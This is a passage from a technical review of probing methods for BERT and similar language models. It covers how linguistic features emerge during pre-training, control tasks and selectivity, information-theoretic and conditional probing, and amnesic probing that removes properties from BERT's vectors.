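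Next-sentence prediction is the task closest to these classifiers, since it uses [CLS] to make a yes-or-no prediction about two passages. It produced BERT-base's steepest average slope, 1.09, and substantial changes well below the top, with a Procrustes distance of 0.32 at 40% depth and 0.86 at 75%. But Billa did not run it with equal steps. The slope may also be steep because BERT's existing output layer initially predicted "next" for 88% of the inputs, although the labels were balanced, so fine-tuning had a strong and consistent error to correct. A new output layer would start with random errors instead.

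When the only loss is at BERT's top classifier, layers 1 to 4 can still reasonably be expected to stay fairly close to their pre-trained state during fine-tuning, whatever the reason. This is less likely in DeRC, which attaches a second loss to layer 4. If the low layers normally change little because they are far from the loss, they should change more in DeRC. Measuring the Procrustes distance at layer 4 in both models would show how far results from an ordinary BERT's low layers apply to DeRC.

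## When features appear during pre-training

Pre-training has already organised the encoder before fine-tuning starts. Most experiments on syntax and meaning probed the encoder only after pre-training, so they could not show when the differences between its layers developed. In *Subspace Chronicles* (2023), Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues probed BERT-base at 58 points during pre-training. Their probes could extract most syntactic information after 0.5% of the training, but information for different tasks did not become concentrated in different layers until much later.

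### Nine tasks at 58 checkpoints

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pre-trained 25 copies of BERT-base for two million steps each, varying the random starting weights and the order of the training data. For five of the copies, they also released checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. The earliest is from step 20,000, when scores on many probing tasks had already levelled off.

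Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore repeated the beginning of these five runs from the same starting weights. They saved 29 more checkpoints per run, every 100 steps from step 100 to step 1,000 and every 1,000 steps after that. The original training text was not public, so they used a similar collection. Including the released checkpoints, they had 290 models, and probing each one on nine tasks took 2,610 probes.

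| Task | What the probe predicts for each token | When the score improves |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | noun, verb and so on | mostly by step 10,000 |
| Topic | which of 20 newsgroups the text comes from | mostly by step 10,000 |
| Semantic tags | one of 69 categories of word meaning | mostly by step 10,000 |
| Dependencies | the word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on | mostly by step 10,000, levels off near 100,000 |
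| Coreference | whether the token belongs to a coreferring expression | mostly by step 10,000, levels off near 100,000 |
| Entities | the type of name, if any | still improving after step 100,000 |
| Sentiment | whether a film review is positive | early, then slightly after step 100,000 |
| Entailment | how two sentences are related | early, then slightly after step 100,000 |
| Question answering | whether the token belongs to the answer | slightly after step 100,000 |

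Some of these tasks are simpler than their names suggest. The coreference probe only has to mark a pronoun and a name each as coreferring, without linking one to the other. Question answering stayed close to the 50% baseline throughout, so the results provide little evidence about reasoning.

Each probe is linear and uses learned mixing weights over the word-piece vectors and all twelve layers. Besides F1, the researchers measured description length as a percentage of its value for the untrained model.

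### Angles between subspaces

A linear probe for c labels uses at most c directions in BERT's 768-dimensional space. These directions span a subspace, and the component of a vector orthogonal to it does not affect the probe's output. Two probes may therefore be equally accurate but use different subspaces.

Suppose the space has two dimensions, and one probe uses the direction (1, 0) while another uses (3, 4). Scaled to length 1, the second direction is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the two is 0.6, which is the cosine of the angle between them, so the angle is 53°. If the second direction were (0, 2), the angle would be 90° and the two directions would have no component in common. If it were (−5, 0), the angle would be 0°, because length and sign don't matter.

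With several directions per probe, the calculation starts from two matrices, Q_A and Q_B, whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span each subspace. The angles come from the singular values σ_i of their product:

M = Q_Aᵀ Q_B, θ_i = arccos σ_i

The calculation uses only the probes' weights, so it can compare two tasks with different sentences and labels, or the same task at two points in training.

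Two random directions in 768 dimensions are typically about 88° apart, so an angle of 45° indicates substantial overlap. A random direction is about 75° from a random subspace with 51 dimensions, the number of part-of-speech labels, so tasks with many labels overlap a little more by chance.

### The fast phase

Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and slowly afterwards. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues call the steep period the critical learning phase, which ends after the model has processed about 133 million tokens. They suggest that training on several related tasks at once, or building linguistic knowledge into the model, might work best during this phase.

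Later gains came mainly from open-ended categories. Scores for nouns, people and organisations kept rising, probably because new names kept appearing in the training text, while scores for pronouns and determiners stopped improving early. Scores for relations between clauses levelled off only towards step 100,000.

The fast phase also appears when the encoder's weights are also updated. The researchers fine-tuned whole models from five of the checkpoints, and performance on most tasks improved the most between steps 1,000 and 20,000. Question answering became usable only after step 20,000.

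It is less certain exactly when the phase ends. The researchers count a task as converged once it reaches 90% of its final F1, but even the untrained model scores over 60% on parts of speech. If the final score were 95%, the threshold would be 85.5%, which the model would reach after only 73% of its improvement. The learning rate also rises over exactly the first 10,000 steps, so a different schedule might move the phase.

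F1 also misses some later changes. The description length for parts of speech kept falling after F1 had levelled off, and the subspaces kept moving. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, a task's subspace shifted by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training, the shift was 5° to 20°. The early checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and the late ones 100,000, so the movement per step slowed far more than the drop in angle.

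Subspaces for the same task were more than 80° apart in models with different random seeds, but only about 60° apart in models with the same starting weights and slightly different training text. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the starting weights affect the representations more than small differences in the data do. But the coordinates of separately initialised networks wouldn't match anyway, so the angle could be large even if both networks arranged the sentences identically.

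### Layers separate late

The centre of gravity of the mixing weights followed a similar path in all five runs. For every task, it moved into the lower half of the model between steps 100 and 1,000, then climbed until about step 10,000. The centres for different tasks then gradually separated and stabilised around step 500,000, a quarter of the way through training. Those for syntactic tasks ended up near the middle of the model, with topic lower and sentiment and entailment higher.

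Müller-Eberstein and colleagues infer that the pipeline order described by Tenney, Das and Pavlick emerges quite late. For most of the fast phase, the tasks draw on much the same layers, which is evidence against the simple account that the model completes a layer for syntax before building meaning on top of it.

The final order seems to reflect how much context each task needs. Topic concerns meaning, but a few words are often enough to identify it, which may be why its probe gives more weight to low layers. The centres also make the tasks look more separate than they are, since the weights for parts of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference all stayed spread over many layers.

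### Tasks share directions, then diverge

Parts of speech and dependencies had very similar subspaces, and coreference was close to both at first. Entities overlapped with parts of speech and semantic tags, but less with dependencies. Question answering and entailment shared directions, and sentiment later shared them too. These similarities grew between steps 10,000 and 100,000, then weakened as the subspaces became more specialised.

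The same groups were already visible in the untrained models, so pre-training did not create them from nothing. The probes for parts of speech, entities and coreference were all trained on the same collection of texts, and some labels depend heavily on particular words. For instance, a pronoun is both a part of speech and a likely sign of coreference. The rise and fall in similarity is better evidence about pre-training than the groups are.

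### What happens between checkpoints

Comparing two checkpoints doesn't show whether a change between them was sudden or gradual. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found a sudden change in BERT-base, in which some attention heads come to focus on a word's grammatical neighbours, such as the object of a verb. In all three runs, this pattern emerged almost entirely within a brief window, during a steep drop in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Shortly afterwards, the model abruptly became better at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

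The released MultiBERTs checkpoints nearest to this window are from steps 20,000 and 40,000, so the whole sequence could occur between them. From step 200,000 onwards, the checkpoints are 100,000 steps apart, too far to show the order of any faster changes.

Most of the dependency probe's improvement came before step 10,000. If the two sets of runs are comparable, a probe can label many grammatical relations before this attention pattern exists, perhaps because the words themselves often reveal the relation.

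Chen and colleagues also intervened in training by penalising attention between grammatically linked words, and the model then did not develop the more complex grammatical abilities. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues describe their study as correlational and recommend interventions like this one for anyone interested in a particular task.

### Correlations in a recurrent model, probes in RoBERTa

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) trained a two-layer LSTM to predict the next word, and separate LSTMs to predict the next word's part of speech, semantic tag or topic. After each of 50 passes through the training data, they used SVCCA, rather than a probe's accuracy, to measure the correlation between the language model's vectors and those of the finished taggers.

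Part of speech had the highest correlation in the recurrent layers, while topic had the lowest and took longest to stabilise. Topic's correlation stayed below that of a control tagger trained on shuffled topic labels. These correlations have a practical ceiling, since two language models that differed only in their starting weights reached just 0.64.

Saphra and Lopez also tried ordinary probes, but their accuracy stayed almost flat while the language model clearly improved. They suspected the probes were memorising each word's most common tag, and concluded that such probes are ineffective for studying training. The later BERT results suggest this conclusion was too strong, at least for Transformers with checkpoints from very early in training.

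In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) pre-trained RoBERTa-base for one million steps and probed about 62 checkpoints. Their linguistic probes were linear and used mixing weights. Other tests, which needed no extra classifier, had the model fill in a hidden word or choose between two sentences.

The linguistic probes reached 97% of their best score within the first 20% of training. Most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of training to reach that level, and many of the reasoning tests showed little learning. This order held when the researchers trained on Wikipedia, news or stories alone. The 20% is much later than the 0.5% reported for BERT, but the two studies used different models, tasks and thresholds. Both support the finding that probes can read linguistic information well before training ends.

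### Encoders trained on speech

De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) studied speech encoders across both layers and checkpoints in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*. They trained six models, each with twelve Transformer layers, on 831 hours of Dutch speech, using two random seeds for each of three training objectives. They analysed a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 100,000.

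Acoustic information levelled off first and syntax last. In the Wav2Vec2 models, the pattern of peaks across layers emerged between steps 10,000 and 50,000 and then stayed fairly stable. The training objective mattered a good deal, however. In models trained to predict labels derived from the inner layers of an earlier model, the different kinds of information developed more nearly in parallel.

The study also includes a baseline model trained on sounds other than speech. The Wav2Vec2 speech model's scores for parts of speech and dependencies rose from the start of training, but they passed the baseline's only around step 25,000 for parts of speech and step 50,000 for dependencies. The early rise therefore doesn't show that the model was learning syntax.

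### New information or easier to read

A probe's score can rise during training, as it can across layers, either because the model's vectors contain new information or because existing information has become easier for that probe to extract. Even an untrained model's vectors contain, in some form, much of the information needed for a probe's task.

In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues replaced their linear classifier with a small neural network. Even on an untrained RoBERTa, the network scored much higher than the linear classifier, and in some cases it came close to the highest score. Such a probe would leave little development to observe during pre-training, so they define knowledge as information that a simple classifier can extract. Description length also depends on the type of probe.

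On this definition, the fast phase is the period in which linguistic information becomes linearly readable. This is a real change in the model, and a useful one, since BERT's own task classifiers are usually linear. But it doesn't show when the information first entered the vectors.

Sometimes a token's vector must gain new information before a probe can detect a feature. For example, the vector can help to predict entailment reliably only if attention has brought in information from the other sentence. Using a linear and a nonlinear probe at every checkpoint would help to distinguish new information from a change in the format of existing information. If only the linear probe's score rises, the format has probably changed. If both scores rise together, new information is more likely, although the nonlinear probe has limits too.

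Falling scores are ambiguous as well. In OLMo-2-7B, Li and Subramani found that accuracy on lemmas declined during pre-training while selectivity rose.

Probing accuracy can also stay flat while the model continues to change. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed OLMo-2 1B, a next-word prediction model, for the difference between sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Accuracy averaged about 95% by step 4,000 and barely changed up to step 36,000. The distinction was first detectable around step 1,000, but not until about step 5,000 when it depended on a combination of words, as in lying to protect or to humiliate someone. The early accuracy mostly reflected how quickly single words became separable.

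To follow the model after accuracy had levelled off, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the vectors and measured how much it took to make the probe fail. After rescaling for the size of the activations, late layers were about twice as robust as early ones. Before rescaling, they had seemed 7 to 15 times as robust, largely because their activations were about eight times as large, so the same noise disturbed them less. Rescaling also removed most of the apparent change late in training.

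## Does a probe find information or learn the task itself?

A probe has its own weights and is often trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples. With enough of both, it could learn part-of-speech tagging from any vectors that identify the words, whether or not the model had learned anything about grammar. High accuracy at a layer could then come mostly from the probe.

### Random labels for words

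Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the probe's own contribution with a task that has nothing to do with grammar. They drew a random part-of-speech tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. The tags were about as frequent as in the real task. In this control task there is no rule to learn, so a probe can only memorise the words one by one, and it has to guess on words that it did not see in training. They then defined

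selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They trained the probes on the first layer of ELMo, the older recurrent model, using about 40,000 sentences and 45 tags. The results in percent were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
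| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. Its high score on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe. It did not help, but cutting the hidden layer to 10 units did help and barely reduced accuracy on real tags.

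Choosing between probes is harder when the larger one is clearly more accurate. Hewitt and Liang also had probes predict which word each word depends on. For the control version, they randomly assigned each distinct word to attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence, and kept that assignment in every sentence. A network with one hidden layer reached 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors with a single matrix, had a selectivity of 6.6 but reached 89.0% on the real task. The simpler probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

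### Two layers, two rankings

ELMo has two layers above its word vectors, and earlier studies had found that the first was better for part-of-speech tagging. Hewitt and Liang compared the two, along with an untrained recurrent layer on top of the same word vectors:

| Linear probe on | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
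| Layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 leads by 0.6 points in accuracy, but layer 2 leads by 5.4 points in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on layer 1 relies more on recognising individual words, which already reveal most tags. The control also indicates that the probe on layer 2 relies much less on word identity than the probe on the untrained layer, although the two are about equally accurate. Accuracy alone would suggest that layer 2 had learned hardly anything about parts of speech.

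Layer 2's higher selectivity does not make it the better layer for parts of speech. Its lead comes entirely from the control task, where accuracy drops by 6 points because individual words are harder to recognise at layer 2. The ranking also does not reverse for every task. Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 was more selective with all their probes, but their results for the simpler dependency probe show a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

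Control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the probe, since the same linear probe scores 71.2% on one layer and 65.2% on the next. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a related objection. Its method, which replaces the separate classifier with prompts, scored 74.5% on random tags. This made it appear to be the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. As a possible explanation, the paper considers that the representations themselves help with the random task.

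A control based on words also doesn't transfer directly to a probe on [CLS], because whole sentences rarely repeat and the probe would have nothing to memorise. The control has to be based on something else that recurs and that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will, when transplanted, let the model recover an answer, and early states succeed more often than late ones. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they detect something besides position. For duplicate questions, a similar control could shuffle the labels among pairs with the same word overlap.

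### A perfect probe would measure the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between finding information and learning the task. Write S for the sentence, R for the model's representation of it and T for the property, such as a word's part of speech. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Probing is meant to measure how much R reveals about T. The natural measure is mutual information, I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R), which is the uncertainty about T before seeing R minus the uncertainty afterwards.
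2. A probe's average loss on new examples cannot be lower than H(T|R). Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is.
3. The model computes R from S alone. By the data processing inequality, I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S).
4. Two different sentences practically never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle S can be recovered from R. This gives I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R).
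5. The two quantities are therefore equal, and the representation contains exactly as much information about T as the sentence does.

These steps don't depend on what the model has learned, so a perfect probe would give the same result for layer 1, layer 12 and an untrained BERT. That result would describe English rather than BERT. The fourth step does need vectors that depend on the sentence, so it fails for [CLS] before the first layer but should hold once attention has mixed in the other tokens.

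Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, since learning words is part of knowing a language. A control task also gives every word a single tag, so "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. They prefer baselines that change the input rather than the labels, for example by replacing BERT's vector with a fixed vector for the word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) replies that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as they are randomised.

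Pimentel and colleagues' experiments with multilingual BERT, which used the best of 50 probes for each estimate, show that the theory does not always predict probe results. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given a fixed fastText vector for the word and to 0.23 bits given BERT's vector, so context removed only another 0.16 bits. In Turkish, the fixed vector left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and BERT's vector left 0.36. In theory, BERT's vector cannot leave more uncertainty than the fixed vector, because it also identifies the word. The probes evidently failed to extract information that was there, even though the researchers had chosen them to extract as much as possible. The researchers acknowledge the problem and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

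### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide such a definition. They first fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and then measure how far the best member of that family can reduce the uncertainty:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

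Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the correct answer y after seeing x, and H_V(Y) is the best average loss without seeing x. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum.) If V contains every possible function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If V is restricted, computation can create usable information. For example, an encrypted message contains as much information about its topic as the decrypted text does, but a reader without the key can only use the decrypted text. BERT's layers may similarly turn information in the input into a form that a linear classifier can use.

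This answers the objection by rejecting its first premise. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept that BERT adds no information to the sentence, and conclude that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing. But "layer 8 encodes word order" is then an incomplete claim, because whether it holds depends on the family of probes. We would have to say that a linear probe can predict word order from layer 8 with a certain loss. Even this leaves out how many examples the probe needs, which description length takes into account.

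Linear probes are a natural choice for BERT's top layer, because the model's own classifier is linear. The case is weaker for layer 4. Its output goes to layer 5, which combines several tokens and applies a nonlinear network, so layer 5 may use information that a linear probe on one vector misses. Very flexible probes have the opposite problem, because they may compute a property that the representation doesn't encode in any meaningful sense. Barez and colleagues make this distinction and recommend extra checks whenever only a nonlinear probe succeeds.

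### What layer 8 adds to layer 7

A property that a probe can read at layer 8 may have come from an earlier layer through the residual connections. Neither selectivity nor usable information can rule this out, since both describe a layer's whole output.

The obvious remedy is to subtract the score of a baseline B, such as the word vectors or a lower layer:

Perf(h) − Perf(B)

This can go badly wrong if the two contain different parts of the answer. Suppose word identity is enough to tag 93 of 100 words, and some layer has lost the word identities but marks the correct tag for the other seven. A probe on that layer alone might get 40 words right, for a difference of −53, even though the layer contains exactly what the baseline lacks. Conditional probing gives the probe both vectors, joined end to end:

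Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

The second probe receives zeros in place of the layer. In the example, the first probe could tag all 100 words correctly and the second could tag 93, so the layer accounts for the other seven. If performance is the negative of the average loss, the difference between the two probes' performance estimates the conditional usable information, I_V(h→Y | B).

Hewitt and colleagues returned to the two layers of ELMo, using the word vectors as the baseline. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits about part of speech for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap but did not reverse it. This suggests that selectivity had overstated the case for layer 2. In RoBERTa, simple subtraction showed part-of-speech information decaying in the later layers. After conditioning, the part that the word vectors could not supply remained readable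 much deeper into the model, so the decline came from losing what the words alone reveal. Conditioning also shrank the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but it did not change the results for entities and sentiment.

To ask what layer 8 adds, the baseline should be layer 7 instead of the word vectors:

Perf([h_7; h_8]) − Perf([h_7; 0])

The cumulative probes of Tenney, Das and Pavlick come close to this, since each new probe also includes the layers below. However, they combine the layers in a weighted sum, which can blur each layer's contribution, whereas joining the vectors keeps the layers separate. A positive result for a linear probe would mean that layer 8 made something linearly readable that was not linearly readable in the same token's vector at layer 7. Layer 8 could have brought it in from another token or only rearranged information already in that vector. A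 result of zero is not conclusive either, because layer 8 could compute a property that was already readable at layer 7.

### Probing only what a layer writes

A more direct approach is to leave out what a layer received and probe only its change to the vector:

Δ_l = h_(l+1) − h_l

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, probed for abstract patterns of repetition, mainly in Qwen3-8B, a model that predicts the next word. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" have no words in common, but both follow the pattern ABBA. Each input contained two complete examples of one of six patterns and the first three words of a third example. The researchers trained a linear probe to name the pattern using inputs from one of two vocabularies, then tested it on inputs from the other, in both directions. This controls for memorisation, because memorising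 the words in one vocabulary cannot help the probe with the other.

Probes on the updates of the middle layers transferred best. At about the same depth, a second set of probes identified the last visible word less accurately. Zhang, Shen and colleagues conclude that the middle layers turn information about particular words into information about rules, and they report the same overall trend in four other models. The probes had only 20 sequences for each pattern in each vocabulary.

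A probe can read a property from a layer's update even if that layer didn't compute it. Attention may have copied the result from another position, where an earlier layer had computed it. The layer may even be erasing the property. If it subtracts a feature from the vector, Δ_l contains that feature with its sign reversed, and a linear probe will read it just as well. This is plausible in these models because Zhang, Shen and colleagues found that middle layers often write updates at right angles to, or opposed to, what the vector already contains. Checking whether the property is easier to read before or after the update would help show whether the layer adds or erases it.

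The formula also needs adapting for BERT, which rescales the vector after each addition. Suppose this rescaling multiplied the sum by 0.8. The new vector would be 0.8(h + F(h)), and the difference from the old one would be 0.8F(h) − 0.2h. A probe on this difference could detect old information from the −0.2h term even if F(h) contained none of it. For BERT, it would be cleaner to probe F(h) itself, separately for the attention and feed-forward steps.

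### Rebuilding the vector from its features

A property can be easy to read and still account for very little of a layer's output. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measure this by turning the probe around. Their "encoding probe" is a linear regression that takes known features of the input and tries to reconstruct the model's vector. Its error is the share of the variation that the features fail to explain:

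UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

SS_res is the sum of the squared reconstruction errors and SS_tot is the total variation of the vectors around their mean. The researchers fit the regression with all the features, then remove one group, refit it and record how much UV rises. If removing a group raises UV from 0.50 to 0.56, that group explains 6% of the total variation beyond what the other features explain.

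The BERT-base experiment used about 180,000 tokens and two groups of features. The lexical group was a fixed fastText vector for each word, and the syntactic group included the word's part of speech, grammatical relation and depth in the parse tree. Removing either group raised the error at every layer, and removing the lexical group raised it more. BERT's vectors therefore contain syntactic information that word identity doesn't fully account for, which an ordinary probe for parts of speech could not have shown.

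However, the syntactic group also included the word's position and the length of the sentence. These are surface features, and BERT receives position as a direct input, so some of the "syntactic" contribution may come from them. Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking the groups, because a group's contribution also depends on how many numbers describe it.

In their speech experiments, they fine-tuned the speech model wav2vec2 to identify speakers, and the two kinds of probe gave very different results. An ordinary probe could still detect speech sounds in the top layers with reasonable accuracy, but removing the phonetic features from the encoding probe hardly changed its error. Speaker identity accounted for nearly all the variation in those layers.

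This would be a useful test for a debiased BERT, in which overlap is easy to decode but may make up only a small part of the [CLS] vector. A small part can still be important, since a classifier can give a large weight to a direction in which the vectors vary little. The encoding probe also measures a layer's whole output, so its result for layer 8 includes anything carried up from layer 7.

### Probe size, pooling, data and seeds

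In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) tested whether the most accurate probe is also the most useful one. They took 25 models, most of which they damaged by training them on scrambled text, and trained probes for seven of the SentEval tasks on each layer's vector for the first token. They used the probes' accuracies to predict how well each model would perform after fine-tuning. Using the most accurate of seven types of probe each time reduced the prediction error by an average of 67.2% compared with random features. Always using a network with 20 hidden units reduced it by 69.5%, and always using a decision tree reduced it by 62.2%. The difference of about two points between the most accurate probes and the 20-unit network is within the uncertainty of about 5% that they estimated for the baseline, so choosing the most accurate probe brought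 no clear benefit.

The amount of training data for the probe mattered more for some properties than for others. Increasing it from 400 to 1,200 examples per class raised the reduction in prediction error from 9.8% to 38.1% for the odd-word-out task, but only from 43.3% to 55.7% for object number. The amount of data also affects comparisons with untrained models. Hewitt and Liang cite an earlier study in which an untrained recurrent network almost matched trained ones on part-of-speech tagging, but fell clearly behind when the probes had less training data. A large training set gives the probe more chances to memorise words, which can hide what the model has learned.

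Pooling can change the shape of a layer curve, as it did in the word-order results for BERT. A study that reports results only for averaged tokens or only for [CLS] may place a property several layers too high or too low.

Random seeds affect both the probe's starting weights and the choice of examples. The starting weights matter little for an ordinary linear probe, because its training loss has no separate local minima to get stuck in. Probes with hidden layers or attention can reach different solutions, as GridLoc did when the layers it weighted most heavily changed from seed to seed. The choice of examples matters for every probe, but a large sample reduces its effect. When Shen and colleagues repeated their BERT-base analysis with ten more seeds, the 95% confidence intervals for the average differences in unexplained variance were less than 0.002 wide.

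## Does the model use what a probe finds?

According to Barez and colleagues, probing studies from 2016 to 2019 found many kinds of information in networks' activations. Controls such as selectivity make these findings more reliable but don't show which information affects a model's answers. To find out, researchers have changed the training data, the vectors inside the model, or the text it receives.

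### A property that cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a chosen property was useless. They selected only the MNLI pairs whose main verbs are both in the past tense. Tense is the same in every example, so it can't help a model tell entailment from contradiction. They built two similar sets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. The three sets had between 43,000 and 102,000 training pairs. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally many ordinary MNLI pairs.

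The networks were older than BERT. One kind simply added up word vectors, and the others were LSTMs that read the sentence in both directions. A probe with 200 hidden units then predicted the property from the sentence vector. The words that carried the property in the probe's training sentences did not recur in its test sentences, so memorising them could not help. These are the probe's accuracies, in percent, for the LSTM that averages its vectors:

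| Property | Network trained on ordinary pairs | Network trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

A probe can read tense with 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, from a network that did not need tense. The ordinary network may still use tense, but the probe's score is not evidence that it does.

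Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, probing accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 64%. Again, holding tense constant made almost no difference.

They also built an artificial task with strings of the letters a and b, in which one string "entails" another if both begin with the same letter. They inserted a c into a random half of the strings. The c had nothing to do with the label, yet a probe detected it well above chance. It was harder to detect in smaller networks, which did the task equally well. Networks may therefore retain irrelevant information when they have spare capacity, as BERT-base presumably does with 768 numbers per vector.

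### Amnesic probing

To test BERT itself, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from its vectors and measured how well it still predicted words. The method in *Amnesic Probing* has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as part of speech, from one layer's vectors.
2. Remove the part of each vector that the probe reads. If the probe reads a single direction w of length 1, the new vector is h − (w · h) w.
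3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors, remove its directions as well, and repeat until a probe does hardly better than always giving the commonest answer.
4. Pass the changed vectors through the rest of the model and compare its predictions with the original ones.

The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. They need repeating because several directions can carry the same information.

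Removing any directions from the vectors might hurt the predictions, so one control removes the same number of random directions. A second control adds the correct labels for the removed property as extra numbers and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop.

The table gives results for the top layer of BERT-base, in percent. The input included the words to be predicted, so BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%.

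| Property | Commonest answer | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
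| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe can easily detect phrase boundaries at the top of BERT, but removing the directions that encode them did not lower the model's word-prediction accuracy. Removing the directions for the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered it by 32 points, compared with 4 points for random directions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no relation to the drop in word-prediction accuracy (absolute rank correlation of about 0.09, p = 0.87). However, six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and the drops are hard to compare because the number of directions removed varied widely.

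Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependencies matter for word prediction too, but the evidence is weak. INLP removed 738 of the 768 directions in the space, and removing that many at random harmed prediction nearly as much. Adding the correct labels back restored accuracy to only 74%, compared with at least 93% for the other properties.

They repeated the experiment with the target word masked, as in pre-training. BERT then predicted 57% of words correctly. Accuracy fell to 33% when they removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags, and to 55% when they removed random directions instead. Removing the tag information reduced accuracy most on function words. It fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In the sentences they inspected, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "final" instead of "a".

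### Where removal hurts

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from one lower layer at a time and then ran the remaining layers. When the target word was visible, removing part of speech had the largest effect at layer 11, a drop of 41 points. Probe scores did not reveal this, since linear probes could read part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer. With the word masked, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, entities at layer 4, and phrase boundaries in layers 5 to 7. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in the middle layers, even though it no longer uses them at the top.

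The results for visible words conflict with the pipeline account, which puts part of speech in the early layers. Elazar and colleagues suggest that removal shows which layers process a property. This claim is too strong, because layer 11 may only be passing on what an earlier layer computed.

Later layers can also restore information that has been removed. When the researchers removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. When they removed it from a higher layer, accuracy was 17 to 46 points below usual. A large effect at layer 11 may be partly due to there being only one layer left to restore the information.

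### Damage to other information

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe can also rely on a feature correlated with the property, even if the property's own feature is enough for perfect accuracy. Training such a probe rewards a wider gap between the two classes, and including the correlated feature can widen that gap.

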